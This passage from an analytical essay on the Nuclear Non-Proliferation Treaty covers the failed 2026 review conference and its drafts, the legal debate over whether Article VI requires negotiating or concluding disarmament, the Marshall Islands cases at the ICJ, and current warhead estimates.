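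Governments evidently think the wording matters. At a preparatory meeting in 2019, the United States objected to reaffirming past commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Most delegations praised the first draft in 2026 for reaffirming "the validity of all existing commitments". Two weeks later, Rauf writes, the draft only "recalled" them.

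### Eleven conferences

Only four of the eleven conferences have agreed on a substantive final document.

| Year | Substantive text? | What delegates agreed, or what stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | A final declaration, based largely on the president's own draft |
| 1980 | No | Disputes over disarmament, especially a test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | A declaration that recorded the split over a test ban |
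| 1990 | No | Mexico and others sought a firmer commitment to a test ban than the United States would accept |
| 1995 | In part | The extension package, without an agreed review of the previous five years |
| 2000 | Yes | A full review and a list of disarmament steps |
| 2005 | No | Disputes over the agenda, the standing of the 2000 commitments, Iran and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Yes | An action plan; the review of past conduct was the president's own |
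| 2015 | No | The United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No | Russia objected to passages on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran disagreed over a paragraph on Iran, among other disputes |

The pandemic delayed the tenth conference from 2020 to 2022. A United Nations text from the preparations for the 2026 conference treats the results of the 1995, 2000 and 2010 conferences as the commitments still to be carried out, and expresses regret that those in 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement.

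At the 1980 and 1990 conferences, the main dispute was between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The last three conferences broke down over regional conflicts, and each time a nuclear-weapon state was among those that refused to compromise. Every party has the same formal veto, but the United States and Russia can bear the blame for using it more easily than a small country, which would face heavy pressure from its allies and donors if it used the veto alone.

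Disagreement over disarmament probably still contributed to these failures. The European Leadership Network's *When the cornerstone cracks* argues that deeper divisions over disarmament, compliance and regional security underlay the 2022 dispute over Ukraine. If a draft contains little that most states want, fewer of them will try to save it when one state objects.

### How the 2026 conference failed

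The eleventh conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) counts diplomats from 130 states. *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript of the final morning's meeting, includes officials' report that they accepted credentials from 131 states, with a few more arriving late. Universal review allows all parties to take part but does not require them to, and almost a third did not.

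On the first day, the United States led a long objection to Iran, which the non-aligned states had nominated as one of the conference's 34 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. Four states eventually dissociated themselves from Iran's election. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran again in February 2026, and Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed nuclear sites, so both sides arrived with serious accusations against each other.

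The president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, tried to avoid the usual rush in the last week. According to Hassan Elbahtimy, a nuclear policy scholar who followed the conference from New York, Viet circulated a "zero draft" on 6 May, whereas delegates in 2022 did not see a comparable text until the final week (*The Clock Ticks Down*, 2026). Viet also kept his first draft to 13 pages. The draft that failed in 2022 ran to 35, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Member State Reactions at the Close of the 2022 NPT Review*.

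| Text | Circulated | Length | Treatment of Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | 13 pages, 91 operative paragraphs | Criticised Iran over safeguards, and noted grave concerns about attacks on its nuclear sites |
| First revision | 13 May | 14 pages | Supported a diplomatic solution; warned against attacks on nuclear sites in general |
| Second revision | 17 May | 93 operative paragraphs | Still supported a diplomatic solution |
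| Third revision | Night of 20 May | 45 operative paragraphs | Stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" |
| Fourth revision | Night of 21 May | 8 pages | Kept that statement, in brackets |

Sources differ on whether the last draft was the fourth or the fifth. Its official symbol ends in "Rev.4", for fourth revision, so it was the fifth draft counting the original.

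Viet hoped that the main committees would negotiate over his draft, but delegates mostly turned their national positions into amendments. Each committee held seven formal meetings, adopted a procedural report and left the disagreements to him. In the last week he took comments on the second revision in order, and delegates spent two full sessions on the preamble alone. Elbahtimy blames this method, because a government will usually give way on one issue only if it gets something on another, and such trades are hard to arrange one paragraph at a time.

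Viet then closed the meetings to observers and negotiated privately. The 2022 conference, though open to every party, had produced much of its text in small groups that most parties did not attend. The Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference* calls this practice efficient but reports that smaller delegations criticised it for leaving them out.

### What fell out of the text

The third revision cut the number of operative paragraphs by more than half. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, reports that it dropped every reference to New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, which had expired in February. The previous version had asked both countries to keep to New START's limits voluntarily. It had also urged the nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war and to keep their weapons at the lowest feasible alert. Under the third revision,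 they would only "explore voluntary measures" to reduce risks.

The language about AI was also weakened. At the request of several states, the first revision named AI as a risk in connection with nuclear weapons, and the second called for full human control over those weapons at all times. The third mentioned only discussions about the risks and benefits of "emerging technologies".

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first and last texts and lists other statements that were removed or weakened, including those on the urgency of disarmament, the growth and modernisation of arsenals, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and binding assurances to states without nuclear weapons. The last text also omits the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean keeping nuclear weapons indefinitely.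 Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments.

On the last night Viet removed three more contested passages, on NATO's nuclear sharing, North Korea, and the IAEA's safety principles for Zaporizhzhia. Russia had apparently objected to the last two. The cuts made the text more acceptable to Russia but upset Japan, South Korea and several European states, and reduced their support for it.

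### Why the president did not table the draft

Only the paragraph on Iran was still in brackets, which usually mark text that delegates have not agreed on. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping the criticism of Iran. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

A president in this position can ask the conference to adopt the text anyway, which forces any opponent to object in public. Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina did so in 2022, and Russia blocked the document. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, explains that Viet's choice of wording would have determined who had to object. The American delegate said that the United States would have joined a consensus on the fourth revision, so putting it to the conference would have isolated Iran. If the text had left out the sentence on Iran,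 the United States would probably have objected instead.

Viet tabled neither version. On the evening of 22 May he announced to the conference that it could not reach agreement, and he later told reporters he had wanted to remain neutral. Some delegations thanked him for not deepening the divisions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026). The American delegate was furious and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage.

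A public objection probably wouldn't have changed much. Russia took the blame in 2022 and still got passages on Ukraine removed four years later. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Iran was the main cause of the failure, but another dispute might have blocked the text anyway. Elbahtimy saw widespread indifference to the final draft, even among the treaty's traditional supporters.

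### Making the nuclear-weapon states answer questions

The most concrete proposal in the drafts would have required the five nuclear-weapon states to present national reports on how they were carrying out the treaty and to discuss them with the other parties. The 2010 action plan had already asked for such reports, and all five states submitted them under common headings in 2014, but the other parties had no regular session in which to ask questions about them.

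Supporters see this as unfinished work from 1995. *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT* (2026), from the British think tank BASIC, traces the effort to "permanence with accountability", the slogan that accompanied the treaty's extension that year. In a March 2026 working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), twelve non-nuclear-weapon states asked the five nuclear-weapon states to make their nuclear doctrines public and to report to the preparatory committee in 2028.

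The proposal was strongest in the third revision, which had also lost much of its content on disarmament. Under that text, the parties would "decide" to hold one plenary session on each nuclear-weapon state's report at every review conference. The UN disarmament office would collect questions from other parties and circulate them beforehand. Elbahtimy thought the president had included this to win over the non-nuclear-weapon states. A nuclear-weapon state could still have answered evasively, but it would have had to do so in front of the other parties.

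A day later, the fourth revision limited the sessions to the next review cycle. It no longer required "interactive discussion" and moved the sessions to a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding international organisations and outside groups. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the revision still provided for structured, in-person discussions. Rauf argues that making the sessions private defeated their purpose. That seems too harsh, since governments could still have asked their questions, though journalists and campaigners could not have checked the answers.

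On the final evening, the United States proposed adopting the seven paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan supported it. Russia and China objected, and China argued that the conference could not pick one part out of a package. A dispute about Iran thus stopped a reform that had little to do with that country. Chatham House attributes the proposal to the conference's president and says Iran also blocked it, but the UN's account of the session attributes the proposal to the United States.

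The parties also needed consensus to set the date of the next conference. The Netherlands and thirty other states wanted it in 2030, after two preparatory sessions. Their proposal did not win consensus, so the parties kept the traditional three sessions, from 2028 to 2030, with the twelfth conference in 2031. Rauf had attacked the Dutch plan because it would leave less time to examine what the nuclear-weapon states had done, so in this case the need for consensus preserved time for scrutiny.

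### Does a missing document matter?

Some diplomats and analysts think observers attach too much importance to the final document. Without one, the IAEA can continue its inspections and the treaty's obligations remain in force. After the 2026 conference, Russia's delegate said the conference had fulfilled its mandate to review the treaty, which is a fair reading of Article VIII(3). PNND's *From NPT Review Conference to the UN General Assembly*, from a network of legislators who support disarmament, adds that proposals can still advance after a conference fails. It credits the 2015 meeting with helping to build support for negotiations on the Ban Treaty, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017.

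History gives this view some support. The 1990 conference failed, yet France and China joined the treaty in 1992 and the parties made it permanent in 1995. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, less than three years after the successful 2000 conference. If final documents strongly affected whether states stayed in the treaty, we would expect commitment to it to grow after successful conferences and weaken after failed ones.

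Elbahtimy calls the relaxed view "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty draws its strength from political authority and its parties' continued investment, and that both weaken when the parties cannot agree even on the treaty's purpose. Review conferences had never before failed three times in a row. Viet called the third failure "disastrous", and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, urged governments to take the run of failures very seriously.

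The argument that failed conferences weaken the treaty is hard to test, because the treaty may lose authority slowly, with few signs until a crisis. So far, there is little evidence that a failed conference by itself has led a state to leave the treaty or seek nuclear weapons. Iran is considering withdrawal, but war gives it a far more immediate reason.

When a review conference fails to agree on a final document, the damage is easier to see in disarmament than in inspections, which continue anyway. The parties depend on these conferences to turn Article VI into specific disarmament commitments. They have agreed on no new ones since 2010 and cannot try again until 2031. Repeated failure therefore hurts the states that want disarmament more than the five nuclear-weapon states that are supposed to disarm.

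For states that want disarmament, a weak document could have been worse than none. They can still cite the 2010 text, the latest that every participating state accepted. If they had adopted the fourth revision, the nuclear-weapon states could have cited its softer language as the new common position. This may explain why so few of the treaty's supporters fought for the revision.

### What the other parties have gained from being heard

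The reviews have given states without nuclear weapons considerable control over what governments must discuss. For example, NATO members would rather not defend nuclear sharing in front of all the treaty's parties, but in 2026 they had to do so for weeks. Pressure from other parties also contributed to the national reports of 2014 and to a procedure for questioning those reports, which nearly passed in 2026.

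The clearest success that year, though a partial one, was keeping support for the 1996 test-ban treaty in the draft text. The United States called several passages on the treaty "problematic" and tried to remove support for it. Thirty-eight states endorsed a joint statement in the treaty's favour, and the next draft was stronger, as the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports. The last draft still underlined the need for nuclear-weapon states to ratify the treaty, but Rauf points out that it no longer recognised a norm against testing. That draft was never adopted.

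The non-nuclear-weapon states were much less successful at getting new promises. After the zero draft, they persuaded Viet to add calls for urgent action and a reference to the lack of progress in good-faith negotiations. France and Russia objected that these additions separated disarmament from the strategic situation. The final text called for "constructive dialogue" that could "facilitate future arms control discussions". The president can write an early draft that reflects what most delegations want, but the final draft has to be one that no determined government will block.

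According to Rauf, the United States said in its closing statement that this was "the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* reports that many countries strongly contest this reading. They could object during the conference, but a review conference has no procedure for settling what the treaty requires.

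## What does Article VI legally require?

Article VI is a single sentence, but lawyers have disagreed for decades about what it requires. The text best supports the reading that every party must negotiate seriously toward an agreement on disarmament but need not reach one. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, went further and found a duty to complete the negotiations. The Court has never decided whether any state has broken Article VI.

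### The sentence, part by part

The commitment comes from "Each of the Parties", so as treaty law it binds all the treaty's members but not India, Israel or Pakistan. Each party "undertakes" something, the same verb that the drafters used for the bans on transferring and acquiring nuclear weapons. Article VI is therefore a legal obligation and more than a statement of hope. What each party undertakes is "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on three things:

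- effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date"
- effective measures towards nuclear disarmament
- a treaty on general and complete disarmament, "under strict and effective international control"

The words "at an early date" apply only to the arms race, and only the third object has to take the form of a treaty. Some summaries omit the third object. Sagan, in *Good Faith and Nuclear Disarmament Negotiations*, and NTI's *Risky Business* both quote the clause only as far as nuclear disarmament, which makes the article look purely nuclear. Quoting only the third object would be more misleading, because it would suggest that states need to discuss nuclear weapons only as part of a plan to abolish armies.

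The drafters left out most of what would make the duty easy to enforce. The clause has no deadline, inspections, penalties, forum for the talks or measure of progress, and the treaty does not give one party the right to take another to court. Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, understood this when he proposed the wording in 1967. According to Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics*, he called the duty an "imperfect obligation", a legal term for a duty that nobody can enforce.

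### A duty to try

The main legal dispute about Article VI is whether it contains a duty of conduct or a duty of result. A doctor who treats a patient with proper care has met a duty of conduct even if the patient dies. A builder who promises a finished house has a duty of result, and does not meet it until the house is finished, however careful the work.

Christopher Ford, an American lawyer and diplomat, makes the fullest case that Article VI imposes a duty of conduct. In *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), he argues that a state complies if, and only if, it makes a good-faith effort to negotiate. His view had official weight because he was the US special representative for nuclear non-proliferation that year. He also discussed Article VI in *Achieving and Sustaining Nuclear Weapons Elimination* (2007), a paper that formed part of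 the US government's preparations for the next review cycle.

Ford first argues that the word "pursue" requires states to try to negotiate, but not to reach an agreement. A state can pursue negotiations and fail, perhaps because the other side never wanted an agreement. When the drafters wanted to require an outcome, they did so, as in Articles I to III. The drafting history also supports this reading, since the superpowers rejected every proposal to write specific disarmament steps into Article VI. The American negotiator Gerard Smith said that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement", because nobody could predict how the talks would go.

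He also argues that a duty to conclude negotiations makes little sense when applied to one state. If France negotiates honestly and Russia refuses to, there will be no agreement, and it would be odd to find France in breach. It would be odder still if France could comply only by accepting whatever terms Russia offered.

The duty to try has some uncomfortable consequences, which Ford mostly accepts. A state would comply if it sincerely sought talks while remaining in an arms race, but might technically not comply if it ended the race without negotiating, though Ford thinks it would be perverse to condemn it for that. He also points out that Article VI binds every party, so if the United States is in breach for doing too little, so are the many governments that have never made any effort towards general disarmament. In his view, Article VI also obliges non-nuclear-weapon states to help prevent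 new arms races, for example by acting against proliferation.

This reading depends on sincerity, which is hard to observe. Ford himself asks what country would admit to negotiating in bad faith, and he proposes that analysts judge each case on the available evidence. In practice, governments judge their own compliance. At the 2005 review conference, according to Sagan, American officials consistently maintained that the United States fully complied with Article VI.

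### A duty to reach a result

The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) is an advisory opinion, a answer to a legal question from a UN body that does not bind states. The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the central answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court concluded that using the weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not say whether that held when a state's survival was at stake.

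The Court then turned to disarmament, which it thought the best way to end this uncertainty. It wrote that Article VI was more than a duty of conduct, because the parties had to negotiate in good faith and also "to achieve a precise result", complete nuclear disarmament. It called this a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations". In their formal conclusions, the judges also declared a duty to "bring to a conclusion negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament in all its aspects". All fourteen judges voted for that paragraph, including nationals of the five nuclear-weapon states.

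There is a good argument for this reading, though the Court barely made one. States negotiate to reach agreement. If endless talks satisfied Article VI, the non-nuclear-weapon states would have received almost nothing in return for a promise that inspectors check every year. The legal scholar Daniel Joyner also treats the whole treaty as a *quid pro quo* contract, according to a critical review of his 2011 book that the Arms Control Association published. In his view, the treaty has three equal purposes because the non-nuclear-weapon states insisted on adding disarmament and peaceful nuclear technology to non-proliferation.

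Ford objects that nobody had asked the Court about Article VI. He cites Judge Stephen Schwebel, who had voted for the paragraph but called it a dictum, a remark on a point the case did not raise. That reduces the opinion's authority but doesn't show that the judges were wrong. The Court's handling of the text is a more serious problem, because it quoted the clause and announced its conclusion in the next sentence, without discussing the drafting history or explaining how a duty to pursue talks came to include a duty to conclude them.

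Legal scholars much less sympathetic to the nuclear-weapon states have made the same criticism. Roscini (2015), in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty*, finds the Court's reading hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the words. He compares Article VI with Article III, which requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections under an agreement "to be negotiated and concluded" with the IAEA. The drafters mentioned both negotiating and concluding in Article III, but only pursuing negotiations in Article VI.

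One could defend a weaker version, in which the parties owe the result collectively and each state owes its own honest contribution. Ford concedes that the parties might arguably be in breach as a group. But a claim against a particular government would still have to show what was wrong with that government's own conduct.

### What good faith adds

A duty of conduct can still be demanding. International courts have often had to decide whether a state was negotiating properly, and Roscini collects the main decisions.

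| Decision | What it requires of negotiators |
|---|---|
| Railway dispute between Lithuania and Poland (1931) | Pursue talks as far as possible with a view to agreement; no duty to reach one |
| Lake Lanoux, France and Spain (1957) | No unjustified breaking-off, abnormal delays, disregard of agreed procedures, or systematic refusal to consider the other side's proposals |
| North Sea Continental Shelf (1969) | Make the talks meaningful, which they are not if a party insists on its position without considering any change |
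| Greek and German war claims (1972) | Make serious efforts to compromise, even if that means giving up strongly held positions |
| Macedonia and Greece (2011) | Judges assess good faith by how a state behaved, and not by the result |

Under these standards, a state can violate Article VI even while taking part in negotiations, but the violation is hard to prove. Roscini notes that judges presume good faith unless shown otherwise, and most of these disputes were between two states with a fairly narrow problem. Disarmament involves nine nuclear-armed states, each of which can plausibly blame another for its own caution.

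David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown, judged good faith separately on each subject of negotiation. In *Parsing Good Faith*, Koplow (1993) argued that the United States had violated Article VI because recent presidents had refused to join negotiations that could lead to a complete ban on nuclear tests. He accepted that other arms talks had recently produced "dramatic, far-reaching successes", but thought they did not make up for the refusal because a test ban had been a key part of the original bargain.

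The treaty text partly supports Koplow. In the preamble, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), the parties recall an earlier promise to seek an end to all nuclear test explosions. But Article VI does not mention testing, and Koplow admits in his abstract that the requirement is "ambiguously stated". His approach has a practical advantage, because an outright refusal to negotiate is easier to prove than insincerity.

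Joyner sets a higher standard. According to Roscini, Joyner thinks Article VI requires states to pursue negotiations "proactively, diligently, sincerely, and consistently", and that these negotiations must aim to eliminate arsenals, not just limit or reduce them. By that standard, most of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow would not satisfy Article VI. Roscini takes a more moderate position, which seems the right standard for judging actual diplomacy. He thinks arms control is consistent with Article VI when it is a first step towards elimination, but not when states use it to put elimination off indefinitely.

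In *Misinterpreting the NPT*, Ford (2011) called Joyner's book the best legal case yet made for its views, but thought it was wrong on the key issues.

Sagan, a political scientist, borrows from American contract law instead. An authoritative summary of that law defines good faith partly as consistency with "the justified expectations of the other party", and lists "evasion of the spirit of the bargain" as a form of bad faith. On this view, a government's promises at review conferences matter even if they were not legally binding, because other states came to rely on them. International judges do not have to follow American contract law, but the idea is useful as a way to judge a state by expectations that the state helped to create.

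### Must nuclear disarmament wait for general disarmament?

A government could accept all of this and still argue that the elimination of nuclear weapons comes last. The best evidence is in the preamble, where the parties express a desire to ease tension and build trust to facilitate the elimination of nuclear weapons "pursuant to a Treaty on general and complete disarmament". Ford takes "pursuant to" to set an order, and infers that the nuclear-weapon states do not have to eliminate their arsenals until such a treaty exists, and that other states share responsibility for creating the conditions for it. American diplomats made a similar argument in 1962, saying that no country would give up its nuclear deterrent unless it was confident that potential aggressors were disarming too.

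The text of Article VI suggests that nuclear disarmament does not depend on general disarmament. It lists the two separately, and the drafters would have had little reason to list nuclear disarmament if it could happen only through general disarmament. Roscini concludes that the article's three objects (ending the arms race, nuclear disarmament and general disarmament) have no chronological or hierarchical order, except that ending the arms race is more urgent. The preamble helps to interpret the article, but it cannot remove one of its objects.

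The practical difference is smaller than it looks. Even on Ford's reading, the parties must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament now, and they may eliminate nuclear weapons first. His reading does rule out the claim that a state breaks the treaty merely by still having some nuclear weapons while large conventional armies exist.

### Do later conference texts change the meaning?

The Vienna Convention's rules for interpreting treaties give weight to later agreements between the parties, as well as to the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. Drafting history is only a supplementary aid. *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty*, a legal study that applies these rules, starts from the premise that the nature and exact scope of the duty are uncertain. Later agreements could therefore matter a great deal in determining what Article VI requires.

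The strongest candidate for an agreed interpretation of Article VI is the list of thirteen "practical steps" to implement it that the parties adopted by consensus in 2000. If the list has that status, it identifies the "effective measures" that Article VI leaves undefined. Joyner has suggested that the final documents of review conferences can be agreed interpretations. Roscini takes no position, but writes that if they are, the nuclear-weapon states have done little to carry out the steps.

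Ford replies that the conference presented the steps as practical policy and never said it was interpreting the treaty. Several steps made no sense as duties for most parties. One, for example, was to bring into force START II, a treaty between the United States and Russia. He accepts that the conference could have adopted an interpretation. Sagan, who is much more critical of American policy, agrees that the steps were not legally binding.

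The thirteen steps probably don't all have the same status. In the sixth, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and the text described nuclear disarmament as something to which all parties are committed under Article VI. Because this wording describes what the article covers, it is good evidence that elimination is the aim of the negotiations. The sixth step is also separate from the step on general disarmament, which weakens Ford's argument about sequence. By contrast, the promise to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, was a new policy commitment, so the United States' withdrawal from that treaty in 2002 did not by itself break Article VI.

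This distinction also affects whether a state can change its mind. In 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service, an American official announced that the United States "no longer supports all 13 steps". A government can drop a political promise on its own, with some damage to its reputation, but it cannot cancel an agreed interpretation for everyone else just by announcing that it has changed its position.

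### The Marshall Islands cases

The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands from 1946 to 1958, while it administered them under a UN mandate. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands, by then independent, filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. Six of them, China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance and did not accept it for these cases, so those applications went no further. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had made declarations that could oblige them to answer.

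Of the three claims, only the one against Britain rested on the treaty itself. The Marshall Islands' main allegations, set out in the International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), were that Britain had failed to pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion, had improved its nuclear weapons intending to keep them indefinitely, and had prevented the non-nuclear majority from carrying out their own part of Article VI by opposing their efforts to start negotiations. The Marshall Islands wanted the Court to order Britain to comply within a year, if necessary by starting negotiations itself.

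India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, so the Marshall Islands argued that the same duties had become customary international law, which binds states regardless of what they have signed. Mohammed Bedjaoui had suggested this as the Court's president in 1996, and the Marshall Islands chose him as its temporary judge for the British case. Roscini thinks the argument fails. A custom needs consistent practice by the states it most affects, along with a belief that the law requires that practice, and the nuclear-armed states outside the treaty have shown neither.

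The Court did not decide any of this. It can hear only a legal "dispute", and on 5 October 2016 it found that none had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its applications. A dispute exists only if the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the other state opposed its views. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two speeches. In September 2013, its foreign minister urged all nuclear-armed states to intensify their efforts. The Court regarded this as encouragement rather than an accusation. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, its delegation accused states with nuclear arsenals of "failing to fulfil their legal obligations". But the delegation did not specify what Britain had done wrong, and Britain was not at the conference.

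The International Court of Justice upheld Britain's objection by eight votes to eight, with President Ronny Abraham's casting vote. It divided nine to seven in both the Indian and Pakistani cases, according to its announcement. Abraham had once had reservations about the line of cases he was applying, but considered himself bound by it.

The votes differed between the cases because Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf changed sides. He rejected the awareness test altogether because, he argued, a court should decide objectively whether two states disagree. He saw no opposing views in the Indian case because India had consistently voted at the UN for negotiations on nuclear disarmament, whereas Britain had voted against such resolutions. A dissent in the British case, published by the International Court of Justice, also criticised the majority for not distinguishing Britain's position from that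 of the other two states.

The majority's approach seems too formal, since Britain could hardly have been surprised that a country with the Marshall Islands' history thought Britain was doing too little to disarm. But the Court did not decide what Article VI requires, whether a matching customary duty exists, or whether any of the three states had complied, so neither side can cite the judgments as a ruling on disarmament.

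### What a state could do now

A government could easily fix the lack of a dispute by sending Britain a letter that identified the breach, waiting for a reply and filing again. Yusuf warned that the awareness test would lead to such repeat applications. Britain prevented this in 2017 by changing its declaration. It no longer accepts the Court's jurisdiction over claims about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states have also consented and are parties to the case. As a result, no state can now bring any of the five before the Court over Article VI without their agreement.

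Even before this change, a claimant would have faced Britain's other objections, which the Court did not need to consider. Britain had argued, among other things, that the Court could not fairly judge it in the absence of the other nuclear-armed states and that a judgment would have no practical effect. The second argument has some merit, because if the losing state defies a judgment, the winner can turn only to the Security Council, where all five nuclear-weapon states have a veto. The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in American federal court, and the courts there dismissed that case too without deciding whether the United States had complied.

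The General Assembly could instead ask the Court for another advisory opinion, this time asking directly about Article VI. No nuclear-weapon state could veto the request. A direct question would resolve Ford's complaint that nobody had asked the Court about the clause, and the judges would have to address the arguments about "pursue" and "conclude" properly. The opinion would still not bind anyone. It could also disappoint the states that asked for it, because judges who examined the clause carefully might well abandon the duty of result.

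For now, Article VI is more useful in argument than in litigation. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, Hood (2026) finds Articles I and II deeply ambiguous about whether NATO allies may host American nuclear weapons, and proposes challenging the practice under Article VI's disarmament duty instead.

### Decades of talks and a modernised arsenal

Suppose a nuclear-weapon state has attended disarmament talks for thirty years without ever walking out or signing an agreement. Over the same period, it has replaced its missiles and submarines with better ones that will last for decades.

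On Ford's reading, the state complies if it sincerely sought an agreement. Modernisation is not in itself a breach, because Article VI doesn't mention it. It might be evidence of insincerity, but the government could reply that its old submarines were wearing out and that it would gladly have traded the new ones away. A critic without access to the government's internal papers would find this hard to disprove.

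Under the Court's 1996 reading, the state has not yet fulfilled its obligation, because there has been no disarmament. It is less clear whether the state has already broken the law, because the Court set no deadline. A claimant would have to show that thirty years was too long and that this state, rather than its rivals, had prevented agreement. A declared policy of keeping nuclear weapons indefinitely would be stronger evidence for the claimant than the new submarines, because a state that plans to keep its weapons permanently is not working towards eliminating them.

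Under the good-faith cases, compliance depends on what happened in the meetings. If the state repeated the same position for thirty years and never seriously considered anyone else's, it broke its duty even if it attended every meeting. If it offered verified reductions, adjusted its terms and met with refusals, it probably complied, even while modernising its arsenal. Koplow would also ask whether it refused to discuss any subject that the original bargain covered. Joyner would find a breach if the talks were only ever about limiting nuclear weapons rather than eliminating them.

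The good-faith test seems the best of these because a state cannot pass it merely by attending talks, or fail it because of its rivals' refusals. It could also apply to diplomacy that falls short of formal bargaining. For example, Evans (2020), in *Creating an environment for nuclear disarmament (CEND)*, asks whether the dialogue of that name, which the United States has promoted, is a good-faith measure under Article VI or "empty gesturing". Answering that requires a record of what governments proposed and how they responded, but no party has to publish one.

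## Have the nuclear-weapon states kept Article VI, and how have the others responded?

Governments don't have to publish what they offer in disarmament talks, but researchers can estimate how many warheads those governments own. The world total is far below its Cold War peak, but the number of warheads that armed forces could use has been rising for years. Since February 2026, no treaty has limited the size of any nuclear-weapon state's arsenal. States without nuclear weapons have responded mostly by making their own rules, and a few scholars have urged them to leave the NPT.

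### Fewer warheads, but more usable ones

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated estimate from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the global peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and the total at the beginning of 2026 at about 12,187, a fall of 83 percent. Roughly 9,745 of the remaining warheads are in military stockpiles, where armed forces hold them for possible use. The other 2,400 or so are retired but still intact.

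The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the same totals, but Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda write both sets of estimates, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. They work from official statements, observations of missiles and bases, and guesses at how much plutonium and enriched uranium each state has produced. The table shows their figures for the five nuclear-weapon states.

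| State | Usable warheads | Retired warheads | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,020 | Roughly stable; likely to load more warheads on each missile |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,342 | Stable or falling slowly; could load more now that New START has ended |
| China | 620 | None counted | Growing, from about 600 a year earlier |
| France | 290 | 80 | Stable in 2025; the president ordered an increase in March 2026 |
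| United Kingdom | 225 | None counted | Stable in 2025; the government has raised its ceiling to 260 |

Together the five own about 96 percent of the world's warheads. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea share the other 510.

The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. During 2025 the total fell by 144 while the number of usable warheads rose by 141, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the usable number has risen for nine years in a row. Part of the latest rise comes from a new estimate of Russia's forces rather than from new warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think the nuclear-armed states may soon add warheads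 faster than the United States and Russia dismantle old ones, which would make the total rise too.

China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other state. It has built three large fields of missile silos in the north, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. But it has far fewer warheads than either. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even if China had 1,000 warheads by 2030, its stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of Russia's or the United States'.

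The British and French increases are smaller, but they reverse earlier policy. Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling to 260. President Emmanuel Macron announced the French increase in March 2026 without giving a number, and said France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

### Where the cuts came from

Arms control treaties, which government officials often credit for the decline since 1986, explain only part of it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated almost 2,700 American and Soviet missiles. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, and New START later lowered the limit to 1,550. These agreements dealt with launchers and deployed warheads, but none required either country to destroy warheads, so a government could have complied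 by moving them into storage.

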